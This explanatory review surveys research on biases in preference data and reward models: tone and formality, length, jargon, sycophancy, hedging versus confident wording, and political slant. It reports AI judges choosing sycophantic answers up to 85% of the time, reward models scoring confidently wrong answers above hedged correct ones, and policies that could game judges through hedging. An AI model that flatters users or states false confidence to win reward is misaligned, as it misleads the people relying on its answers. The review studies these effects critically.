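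These features account for much of what a reward model can learn from the same labels. Movva and colleagues measured prediction with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing.

That share was 93% on Arena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the audit misses most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the features describe only the responses, not the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that a simpler predictor's AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674 when they added information about how each response related to its prompt.

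### Jokes on Reddit, formality in PRISM

The table shows the features most closely related to register.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | A joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9 |
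| PKU-SafeRLHF | Formal, impersonal, bureaucratic tone | +5 |
| Community Alignment | Impersonal, analytical description | −9 |
| Tulu 3 | Serious tone without humour | −12 |

The small effect of jokes on Reddit may be due to chance. Twelve of the 25 Reddit features significantly predict votes, and twelve have effects of 6 points or more, so the joke feature is probably not one of the significant ones.

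The descriptions also vary between datasets, which makes the numbers hard to compare. Movva and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 mini apply one set of descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal, expressive tone was a strong advantage on Arena but a disadvantage in PRISM, where it had the largest effect of any feature compared.

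Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Feedback Forensics*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, for 40 traits, and compared its judgments with the human votes. PRISM raters favoured more polite and less casual language than Arena voters did.

Both studies use language models to identify register, and different models can give different results. Findeis and colleagues also measured how casual various chatbots were compared with GPT-4o, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03, almost the same as GPT-4o, when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the rater, but 0.63 when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. The direction of the difference between Arena and PRISM is therefore more reliable than its size.

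Some of the largest effects Movva and colleagues found had little to do with register. On Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, often because voters chose a rival answer with unsafe content. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points, and emphasising environmental sustainability lowered it by 34.

Movva and colleagues suggest that annotators in Community Alignment disliked environmentalism in answers because it was off topic. The annotators were not generally hostile to it, since 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one pair, the user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer began by saying that sustainability should come first. A reward model could learn from such pairs to penalise mentions of sustainability even when they are relevant, as in an answer about insulating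 a house.

### Different people or different situations

The seven datasets have different raters, questions and answers, so comparing them cannot show why their preferences conflict. On Reddit, people wrote the answers, and the audit kept only pairs where the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. A joke can entertain many readers of a thread without helping the person who asked the question. PRISM's organisers encouraged paid raters to discuss their values and controversial topics, and a joke about abortion could easily seem out of place.

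The same person might therefore upvote a joke on Reddit and mark one down in PRISM. If so, the two sets of labels don't contradict each other, and a reward model could in principle learn from the prompt when to reward informality. Giving informality the same bonus on every prompt would miss this difference, as with hedging.

MultiPref, a dataset that Findeis and colleagues analysed, comes closer to isolating differences between raters because different kinds of rater judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. Their measure, strength, combines how often a trait applies with how often the answer showing it wins. If one answer is more formal in half of all pairs, and the more formal answer wins 60% of those, the strength is 0.10. Formal language had a strength of 0.10 to 0.11 for experts, 0.12 to 0.13 for non-experts and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo.

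All three kinds of rater leaned towards formal answers, and experts differed little from non-experts. However, the measure does not adjust for length. Longer answers won more often in MultiPref too, so some of the apparent preference for formality could be a preference for length.

Individual raters differ in what they reward. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in the Community Alignment dataset prefer paragraphs to lists, although the average preference for lists is strong. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimates how much each PRISM rater's scores depended on length. Few Arena users have voted often enough to allow such an estimate. In PRISM, an answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 100.

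Raters differed consistently in how much weight they gave length, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less. But most raters had held only about six conversations, too few for reliable individual estimates. Chen, Zheng and Zhu predicted raters' choices at most 0.13 percentage points more accurately when they used personal information. Length also added 1.7 points more to an answer's score in conversations about controversial issues.

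Even the advantage of longer answers does not hold everywhere. In *The State of HUMAINE*, Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, reports on a project in which British and American participants talk to two models and then compare them. The winners were slightly more concise than the losers. Demographics explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judged, but small differences between individuals add up across thousands of votes, so models known more for style than for substance ranked three or four places higher in the UK than in the US.

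### Matched pairs for five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues used matched pairs of answers to test whether reward models favour length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness for their own sake. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then rewrote each answer twice to make the pairs.

The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where vagueness is clearly a flaw. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

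Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models trained on the Skywork collection and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They calculated each model's skew rate and its miscalibration rate, which is how often it disagreed with the human majority. The table compares the skew rates of people and reward models for four of the features.

| Feature strengthened | Human majority | Reward models |
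|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat lower |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. The rate was 12.6% for structure, 40.6% for sycophancy, and more than 50% for both jargon and vagueness, where the models did no better than chance. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, and they also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

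Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human judgments. On the length pairs, individual raters agreed with the majority only 71.9% of the time, even though the majority included their own vote. Three people choosing at random, and never choosing "tie", would have agreed with it 75% of the time. Raters still leaned clearly towards the shorter version overall, which random choices would rarely produce, but their judgment on any one pair was unreliable.

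The evidence on vagueness has other weaknesses. Because the questions needed specialist knowledge, Bharadwaj and colleagues judged these pairs themselves, knowing what the experiment was testing. For the vague version, they also asked GPT-4o to touch on more topics and sound comprehensive. In the example they print, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, possibly because of its structure or breadth.

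### Whether reward models magnify human bias

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favour the strengthened versions and people did the opposite. The paper describes the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' preferences than of people's, and takes this as evidence that reward models magnify slight biases in their training data. But magnification would mean that the models leaned the same way as people, only more strongly.

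The averages also combine very different results. By the rough conversion between win rates and correlations, the reward models' skew rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79 for structure and about −0.05 for jargon. Much of the models' average may therefore come from structure, where people chose the strengthened version as often as the models did.

The reward models and the new human raters both chose the structured version in 89.5% of the constructed pairs. Structured responses won 65.5% of the time in the Skywork sample, but this difference does not by itself show that the reward models magnified a bias in the labels they learned from. The constructed pairs isolate structure, whereas differences in content can outweigh it in ordinary pairs.

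The reward models did not magnify the Skywork sample's preference for jargon either. They chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of the constructed pairs, below its 54.4% win rate in that sample. The gap between models and people arises because the new raters strongly rejected jargon. GPT-4o had added terminology meant for technical readers to answers to ordinary one-sentence questions. In natural data, jargon may appear more often in answers to technical questions, where it belongs. The reward models' error seems to be failing to penalise jargon when the question does not call for it.

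The reward models' preference for longer versions is harder to trace to the labels. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which invites padding, and raters usually chose the shorter version. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a similar correlation between length and the labels in the Skywork sample, which suggests that those labels did not favour length either. The preference may come partly from the language models the reward models were built on. Zhang and colleagues' reward model likewise slightly favoured bold text when its preference data contained none. Reward models can also favour the style of particular language models, though *One Bias After Another* (2026) links this to only about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average.

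Skew rates are a poor test of magnification because they show which version scores higher but not by how much. Suppose a reward model gives jargon a bonus of 0.18 points, which matches jargon's win rate in the Skywork sample. On perfectly matched pairs, the version with jargon would then score higher every time. The skew rate would be 100%, even though the model had learned the preference in the labels exactly.

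A better test would compare the reward model's bonus for jargon with the bonus in the labels. Researchers could fit the same regression twice on held-out Skywork pairs, once to the labels and once to the win probabilities implied by the reward model's scores. If the coefficient for jargon were larger in the second fit, the reward model would have magnified the preference in its training data.

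## Confidence mistaken for correctness

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer, and the rater who judges the reply may not know it either, so both may rely on how confident the reply sounds. Confident wording could distort training in three ways: raters might prefer it, they might miss more errors in it, and reward models might give it higher scores. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a rater who dislikes "I think" may still catch every mistake, and a reward model can penalise hedges more heavily than any rater did.

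### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for hedges and for certainty markers, such as "I'm 100% certain". Both were less common in chosen texts than in rejected ones. Certainty markers appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and hedges in 4.47% and 5.02%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 8% less often than texts with certainty markers and 9% less often than plain texts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty.

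However, raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with certainty markers, so a certainty marker reduced a text's chances of being chosen about as much as a hedge did. Some raters may dislike any comment on how sure the writer is. The effects are also small. Raters chose the plain text in about 52% of these comparisons if the 9% is a ratio, or about 55% if it is a gap in percentage points.

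Hedged texts may also lose because they contain more mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a test of how language models express doubt, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. If the older datasets had a similar pattern, raters who penalised only errors would still have chosen fewer hedged texts. Hedging would then be a partly informative cue, like length.

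Zhou and colleagues also used an open reward model trained on these datasets to score replies to questions about capital cities. Some replies opened with phrases such as "I think it's". Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies with certainty markers 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% preference for the plain one, far stronger than any preference in the labels. The test probably exaggerates the difference, because a hedge makes up much more of a one-line reply than of a long answer.

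### Errors that assertive wording hides

*Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to write assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Some outputs had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and another gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as an expert standard.

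| Hidden instruction | Crowd's factual error rate, relative to experts' (points) | Crowd's rate of misreporting the source material, relative to experts' (points) | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −5.3 | −7.9 | 2.95 |
| None | −16.2 | −10.6 | 3.75 |
| Assertive | −22.3 | −16.9 | 3.84 |

Crowdworkers underestimated both kinds of error throughout, most of all when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the experts found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The experts were testing their own hypothesis, so their labels are not an independent standard, but a gap that grows from 5 to 22 points is hard to explain by that alone.

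The quality scores are weaker evidence of a bias. Caution lowered them by 0.80 and assertiveness raised them by only 0.09, which fits the pattern in the preference datasets. But the cautious instruction made some answers worse. One answer to a question about making sloe gin disclaimed much knowledge of the drink and described how to make regular gin. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues excluded them when comparing error rates. Across all outputs, assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, which doesn't show whether confidence made texts seem better or quality made them seem more confident.

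### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models respond to a bare statement of confidence. They took the better and worse replies from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and attached random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) ratings to the replies. The last column of the table shows the Llama 3 reward model after a correction they devised.

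| How often the model preferred... | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3 reward model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the better reply, with no ratings | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| a high rating on the better reply | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| a high rating on the worse reply | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| the better reply rated low over the worse reply rated high | 41% | 64% | 48% | 69% |

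The models reasonably preferred a high rating on a good reply, but they wrongly preferred one on the worse reply too. Random ratings reversed most of ArmoRM's choices, even though the replies had not changed. A worse reply in RewardBench isn't always false, so the test is more direct evidence that the models ignored quality in general than that they ignored truth.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections for use with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training a policy against a reward model. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of the same reply with different ratings. Its loss for each preference pair is

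−log σ[R(better, high) − R(better, low)] − log σ[R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)],

where σ is the logistic function. This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on the better reply and low confidence on the worse one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence rating from the reply, scores what remains, and compares that score *r* with a running average *m* of recent scores. The policy then receives

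*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5),

where *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 1 point above average gains a point for stating full confidence and loses a point for stating none. For a reply 1 point below average, the adjustments are the other way round.

Neither correction checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M relies on the preference label and PPO-C on the reward model's score. PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, but training on preference pairs does not make those scores comparable. If all answers to a question score low, a correct one would count as below average, and the policy would learn to express low confidence in it.

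Leng and colleagues then trained policies and asked them to rate their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence. AUC here is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, so 0.5 means the ratings are uninformative. The table averages the paper's results for Llama 3 8B over the six sets, each answered with and without step-by-step reasoning.

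| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 54.9% | 38.7 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.2% | 35.5 | 0.56 |
| PPO with prompts asking for confidence | 58.8% | 40.3 | 0.52 |
| PPO-M | 60.2% | 31.5 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 59.7% | 27.1 | 0.56 |

Both corrections reduced calibration error without lowering average accuracy, and scores on two general chatbot benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But AUC hardly changed, so the policies seem to have learned to state less confidence overall without getting better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The paper reports that both methods consistently raised AUC, but these averages support that claim only in comparison with PPO that used confidence prompts and an uncorrected reward model.

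A version for DPO, tested on Mistral 7B, did better, cutting calibration error from 36.2 to 22.4 points and raising AUC from 0.56 to 0.63 on the same kind of average. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reached 28.3 points and an AUC of 0.57, so extra training alone does not explain the whole improvement.

### What newer tests show

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but newer reward models still show the bias. *One Bias After Another* tested four recent ones along with the older model that Zhou and colleagues had used. Each model chose between a right and a wrong answer, first with both stated without hedging and then with the right one introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points, while the older one lost 9.4, though its accuracy was already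 close to chance.

For one leading Skywork model, the paper's figures imply that the rate of ranking the right answer first fell from about 73% to 46% when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was flat, so the model chose the wrong answer more often than not. The penalty for hedging depended little on whether the model could identify the right answer. On a general knowledge exam, it scored the flat version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the flat answers correctly, and 98.6% when it had not. The paper reduces this bias by using probes to remove a direction from the model's internal representation.

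The same Skywork model did much better on a benchmark of full chatbot replies in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026). They made the worse reply in each pair more assertive and the better one less so, then measured how often this reversed a correct judgment. The rate was 6.3% for the Skywork model, 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 20% for several other reward models, and 68.4% for the worst AI judge. Full replies differ in many ways besides tone, so they give a judge more evidence than a single short answer does. The benchmark also kept only pairs where another AI judge still preferred the better reply after the rewrite, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

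AI judges also penalise hedging in long documents. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in both a confident and a hedged style. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. The confident version scored higher 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version.

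Hedges mattered more than emphatic wording in this experiment too. All three reviewers tested gave the confident papers lower scores when hedges were added, while removing words such as "clearly" significantly changed only one reviewer's scores. But the hedged versions were rather extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that a paper with so many qualifications had weaker evidence.

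### A tie-breaker between correct answers

For *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote short answers to 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each answer was right or wrong, and assertive or hedged. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also saw a reference answer. When two answers were both right and differed only in style, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four ties.

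Other results from the same study rule out a general bias against hedging and show that assertiveness decided the judge's choice only when the two answers were equally correct. When the judge marked answers one at a time, it accepted 99.92% of the correct hedged answers and 99.84% of the correct assertive ones. When it compared a hedged right answer with an assertive wrong one, it chose the wrong answer only twice in 1,280 comparisons.

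Datta and Baitalik tested only one judge with one prompt, and they describe its preference for assertive answers as specific to the protocol and the task. A short assertive answer looks more like the reference, so the judge may have been rewarding the expected format. In their pilot, the judge accepted only 60% of correct hedged answers, against 95% of assertive ones. Much of that gap came from unnatural wording, especially in Hindi, and it vanished once they rewrote the templates.

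An earlier benchmark, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), did find a penalty on hedges when judges scored answers one at a time, and so did Macharla Vasu and colleagues. Scoring answers this way therefore does not reliably remove the penalty. The reference answer probably made the difference, because a judge that has one can check correctness directly instead of inferring it from tone. Reward models normally have no reference answer, and in *One Bias After Another* a hedge often outweighed correctness.

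### An answer with a 60% chance of being right

Suppose a chatbot has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. It can state the answer flatly or say, "I think so, but I'm only about 60% sure." Readers tend to take a flat statement as a confident one. In a trivia game run by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, players relied on an AI helper's flat answers nearly 90% of the time, as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

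A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that forecasters get the best average score by stating their true confidence. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Phrasing | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, taken as 100% sure | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
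| Hedged, 60% sure | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The scoring rule favours the hedged version of the answer, but a rater who gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.2 points for sounding sure favours the unhedged one. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the unhedged version earns 0.8 points on average and the hedged version 0.6. The unhedged version would still win by 0.2 points if that chance were only 10%, so a policy trained on this rater's scores learns never to hedge.

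Even a rater who uses the Brier score can reward overconfidence by adding a small bonus for confidence. If *p* is the chance of being right and *q* is the stated confidence, the average Brier penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* = *p*. If the rater also adds a bonus of *b* × *q*, the best choice becomes *q* = *p* + *b*/2, capped at 1. With *b* at 0.4, the policy scores best by stating 80% confidence in an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

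*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with a reward for correctness combined with a Brier penalty. If the two count equally, an answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average when the model states 60% confidence, and 0.6 − 0.40 = 0.20 when it states full confidence. The correctness reward is needed because a model could otherwise get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. With the correctness reward, that answer still avoids the Brier penalty but earns nothing.

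Another design encourages a model to abstain when it is unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore answer if λ is 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, but abstain if λ is 2, which raises it to 67%.

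### When a hedge deserves a penalty

Developers could reply that needless hedging is a real fault and that a reward model should penalise it. Under the Brier score, this holds when the answer is likely enough to be right. If the answer is 95% likely to be right, a flat statement, treated as 100% confidence, has an average penalty of 0.05, and a hedge that conveys 60% confidence has one of 0.17. The hedge has the lower average penalty when the chance of being right is below 80%, so a fixed penalty on hedges is right for some answers and wrong for others.

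*One Bias After Another* sets out how a reward model should rank answers when it can judge whether they are correct: assertive and correct first, then hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, and assertive and wrong. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini's preference for the assertive version was appropriate when both answers were correct. The reward models' error was to prefer the assertive version of most wrong answers too.

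People make worse decisions when a chatbot hedges too much, but they may recover more easily than from overconfidence. In another version of the trivia game, the helper hedged some correct answers early on, and players correctly decided whether to rely on it only 66% of the time in those rounds. Once the hedges became accurate, this rose to 98%. When the helper expressed confidence in some wrong answers, players started at 76% but reached only 86% afterwards. Each version had only 25 players, so the exact figures are uncertain.

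A reward can discourage needless hedging without discouraging all of it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows longer captions more uncertain phrases before it reduces the reward. Each hedge beyond the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop a model from gaming the judge by hedging everything. But it counts hedges without checking whether they are warranted, so a caption for a blurred photograph could lose reward for being honest. A penalty on length can also make a model overconfident, since hedges take up words.

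Hedges are most useful on answers that deserve doubt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to an AI partner's incorrect messages. People's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct messages did not change significantly. When the system chose where to hedge, 31% of its hedges fell on correct messages, and the hedges had no significant effect on acceptance.

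Current models also hedge in the wrong places. *Wrong with Confidence* found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and that whether an answer was hedged predicted its correctness only slightly better than chance. Removing the penalty on hedges would let a model express doubt more often, but the model would still need a reward tied to correctness to learn which answers to doubt.

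## Political framing in human ratings and reward models

A rater who cannot check a factual answer may judge it by how confident it sounds. When much of a dispute is about values, as with abolishing the death penalty, there may be no right answer to check, so raters may give higher marks to answers they agree with. Psychologists studied this tendency long before chatbots existed, using research reports and political arguments.

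### Rating evidence and arguments

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group found the study that confirmed its own view more convincing and rated that study's methods more highly.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran a test closer to rating chatbot answers. In two experiments, 126 and 136 politics students rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action, from 0 to 100. The arguments came from interest groups and party platforms, and Taber and Lodge edited them to be similar in length and complexity. They repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly.

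The students still tended to rate arguments for their own side as stronger. This bias was systematic among those who knew the most about politics or felt most strongly about the issue. Developers therefore can't rely on instructions to be fair, or on politically knowledgeable raters, to remove it. However, the students all attended one university, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about two to one in the first experiment and three to one in the second.

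PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes two experiments in which agreeing with an argument affected its rating about three times as much as the argument's quality did. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their own beliefs, and the results were the same. The ratio depends on the arguments used, and would be smaller if the good and bad ones differed more in quality.

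Raters may judge answers they disagree with more harshly partly because they read them more closely. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. A rater could find real flaws in an answer they disagree with and miss similar flaws in one they like. Their labels would then favour one side overall, even though each label seemed justified.

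Lord and colleagues also reported in their 1979 experiment that reading mixed evidence made both sides more extreme, but this finding has held up less well. Taber and Lodge point out that participants had only described how their views had changed, and that several later studies comparing attitudes before and after did not find the effect. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that such polarisation is real but infrequent.

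In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one modelled on the 1979 procedure. They report no group of partisans, liberals or conservatives whose views moved against the information. After adjustment for other factors, information in favour of raising the minimum wage increased people's preferred hourly minimum by $1.51 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans. Information against a rise lowered it by $1.38 among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans.

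These results are about changes of opinion, but a preference label records a judgment of quality. Someone can learn from an argument and still rate it lower because they disagree with it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on two controversial issues. The doubts about polarisation do not undermine that result.

A rater who gives an unwelcome conclusion a lower mark may not be biased, because someone with strong evidence that a claim is false has good reason to doubt a study that supports it. Taber and Lodge apply a stricter standard, that people should assess new evidence independently of what they already believe. By either standard, a rater who marks down a clear, accurate summary of the other side's case is making a mistake.

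### How Americans rate political answers from chatbots

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then judged the slant of the answers, in 180,126 evaluations (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

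The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People found the resulting answers less biased, rated them higher in quality and trusted them more. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that the instruction reduced perceived left-leaning bias most among Republicans.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall compares quality ratings by the raters' party. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party and independents did. But all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones. On these questions, raters seem to have cared more about finding an answer balanced than about agreeing with it.

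This pattern could arise partly because people call an answer slanted when they dislike it for another reason. The neutrality instruction is better evidence because the researchers themselves changed the answers. However, the instruction can change more than the slant. One Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while a neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides. Raters may have preferred the neutral kind of answer because it was more complete.

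Neutral answers also used more words such as "complex" and "careful". In the preference datasets that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched, raters chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. People may want an answer to acknowledge both sides of a dispute about values, but the same caution can look like ignorance on a factual question.

The answers to most of the 30 questions depended on values, so the results may not apply to factual questions with political associations. Hall told Harrison that people might perceive even a plain statement of fact as biased. If so, training a chatbot to seem neutral could teach it to be vague about the causes of global warming.

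### Raters' politics in preference datasets

If raters prefer answers that match their politics, the labels will depend on who the raters are. Suppose left-leaning raters choose the left-leaning answer in 60% of political pairs, and right-leaning raters choose the right-leaning answer equally often. With equal numbers of left- and right-leaning raters, the biases cancel out and both kinds of answer win half the time. If three quarters of the raters lean left, the left-leaning answer wins 55% of the time, and a reward model would learn to add 0.20 points to its score.

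Nobody seems to have measured how raters' ideology relates to the quality ratings they give in PRISM, Community Alignment or Arena. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) lists nine traits of PRISM's raters, including religion, education and region, but not politics. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compared two groups of PRISM raters chosen because their preferences among models differed from the average. One group strongly preferred concise answers, while the other often wanted more detail. The samples were small (30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other), and the comparison does not show whether politics played any part.

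Community Alignment is a better dataset for studying whether annotators' politics affect their choices, because its annotators reported their political position. Researchers could label the slant of each answer and test whether left-leaning and right-leaning annotators chose differently between the same two answers. Movva and colleagues found that annotators marked down answers stressing sustainability, but that result averages over all annotators, so it can't show whether the two groups differed.

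Sap and colleagues showed that annotators' politics affect toxicity labels, but they did not study ratings of helpfulness.

### Left and right statements in reward models

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to one side's positions. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents," and the right-leaning one is "Paid family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers."

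TwinViews tests political positions rather than framing in the narrow sense. A test of framing would pair two statements that make the same claim in different vocabulary, one using "death tax" and the other "estate tax", for example. A reward model could be neutral between those phrases and still favour one side's policies.

Fulay and colleagues first tested three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects. All three scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was larger in larger models. Size may not explain this trend, because the models also differed in their training data and methods. Even if size had no effect, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

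The researchers then trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, an open language model whose training data are public, and used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, questions designed to draw out common misconceptions
- FEVER, claims about entities in Wikipedia
- SciQ, science questions
- 4,000 simple true and false statements generated by GPT-4 and Gemini

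Before training, the researchers searched the datasets for political content and removed what they found. This content made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets.

In eleven of the twelve combinations of model size and dataset, the model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. But the twelve results are not independent, because models of different sizes were trained on the same data and evaluated with the same political test. If each dataset shifts all the models trained on it in the same direction, there are closer to four independent results, one per dataset, than twelve.

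The political lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression with one coefficient for right-leaning statements in general and an adjustment for each topic. The table shows their sum for selected topics. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
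| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.37 would mean an 80% preference for the left-leaning statement, and a gap of 0.23 would mean 56%. The lean in the models trained on truthfulness is therefore slight on most topics. The two columns average over different models, whose scores may have different scales, so the pattern within each column is more informative than the comparison between them. The paper reports that both kinds of model preferred right-leaning positions on tax, but for the ordinary models that preference is about the size of its standard error. The published figures imply a standard error of roughly 0.12.

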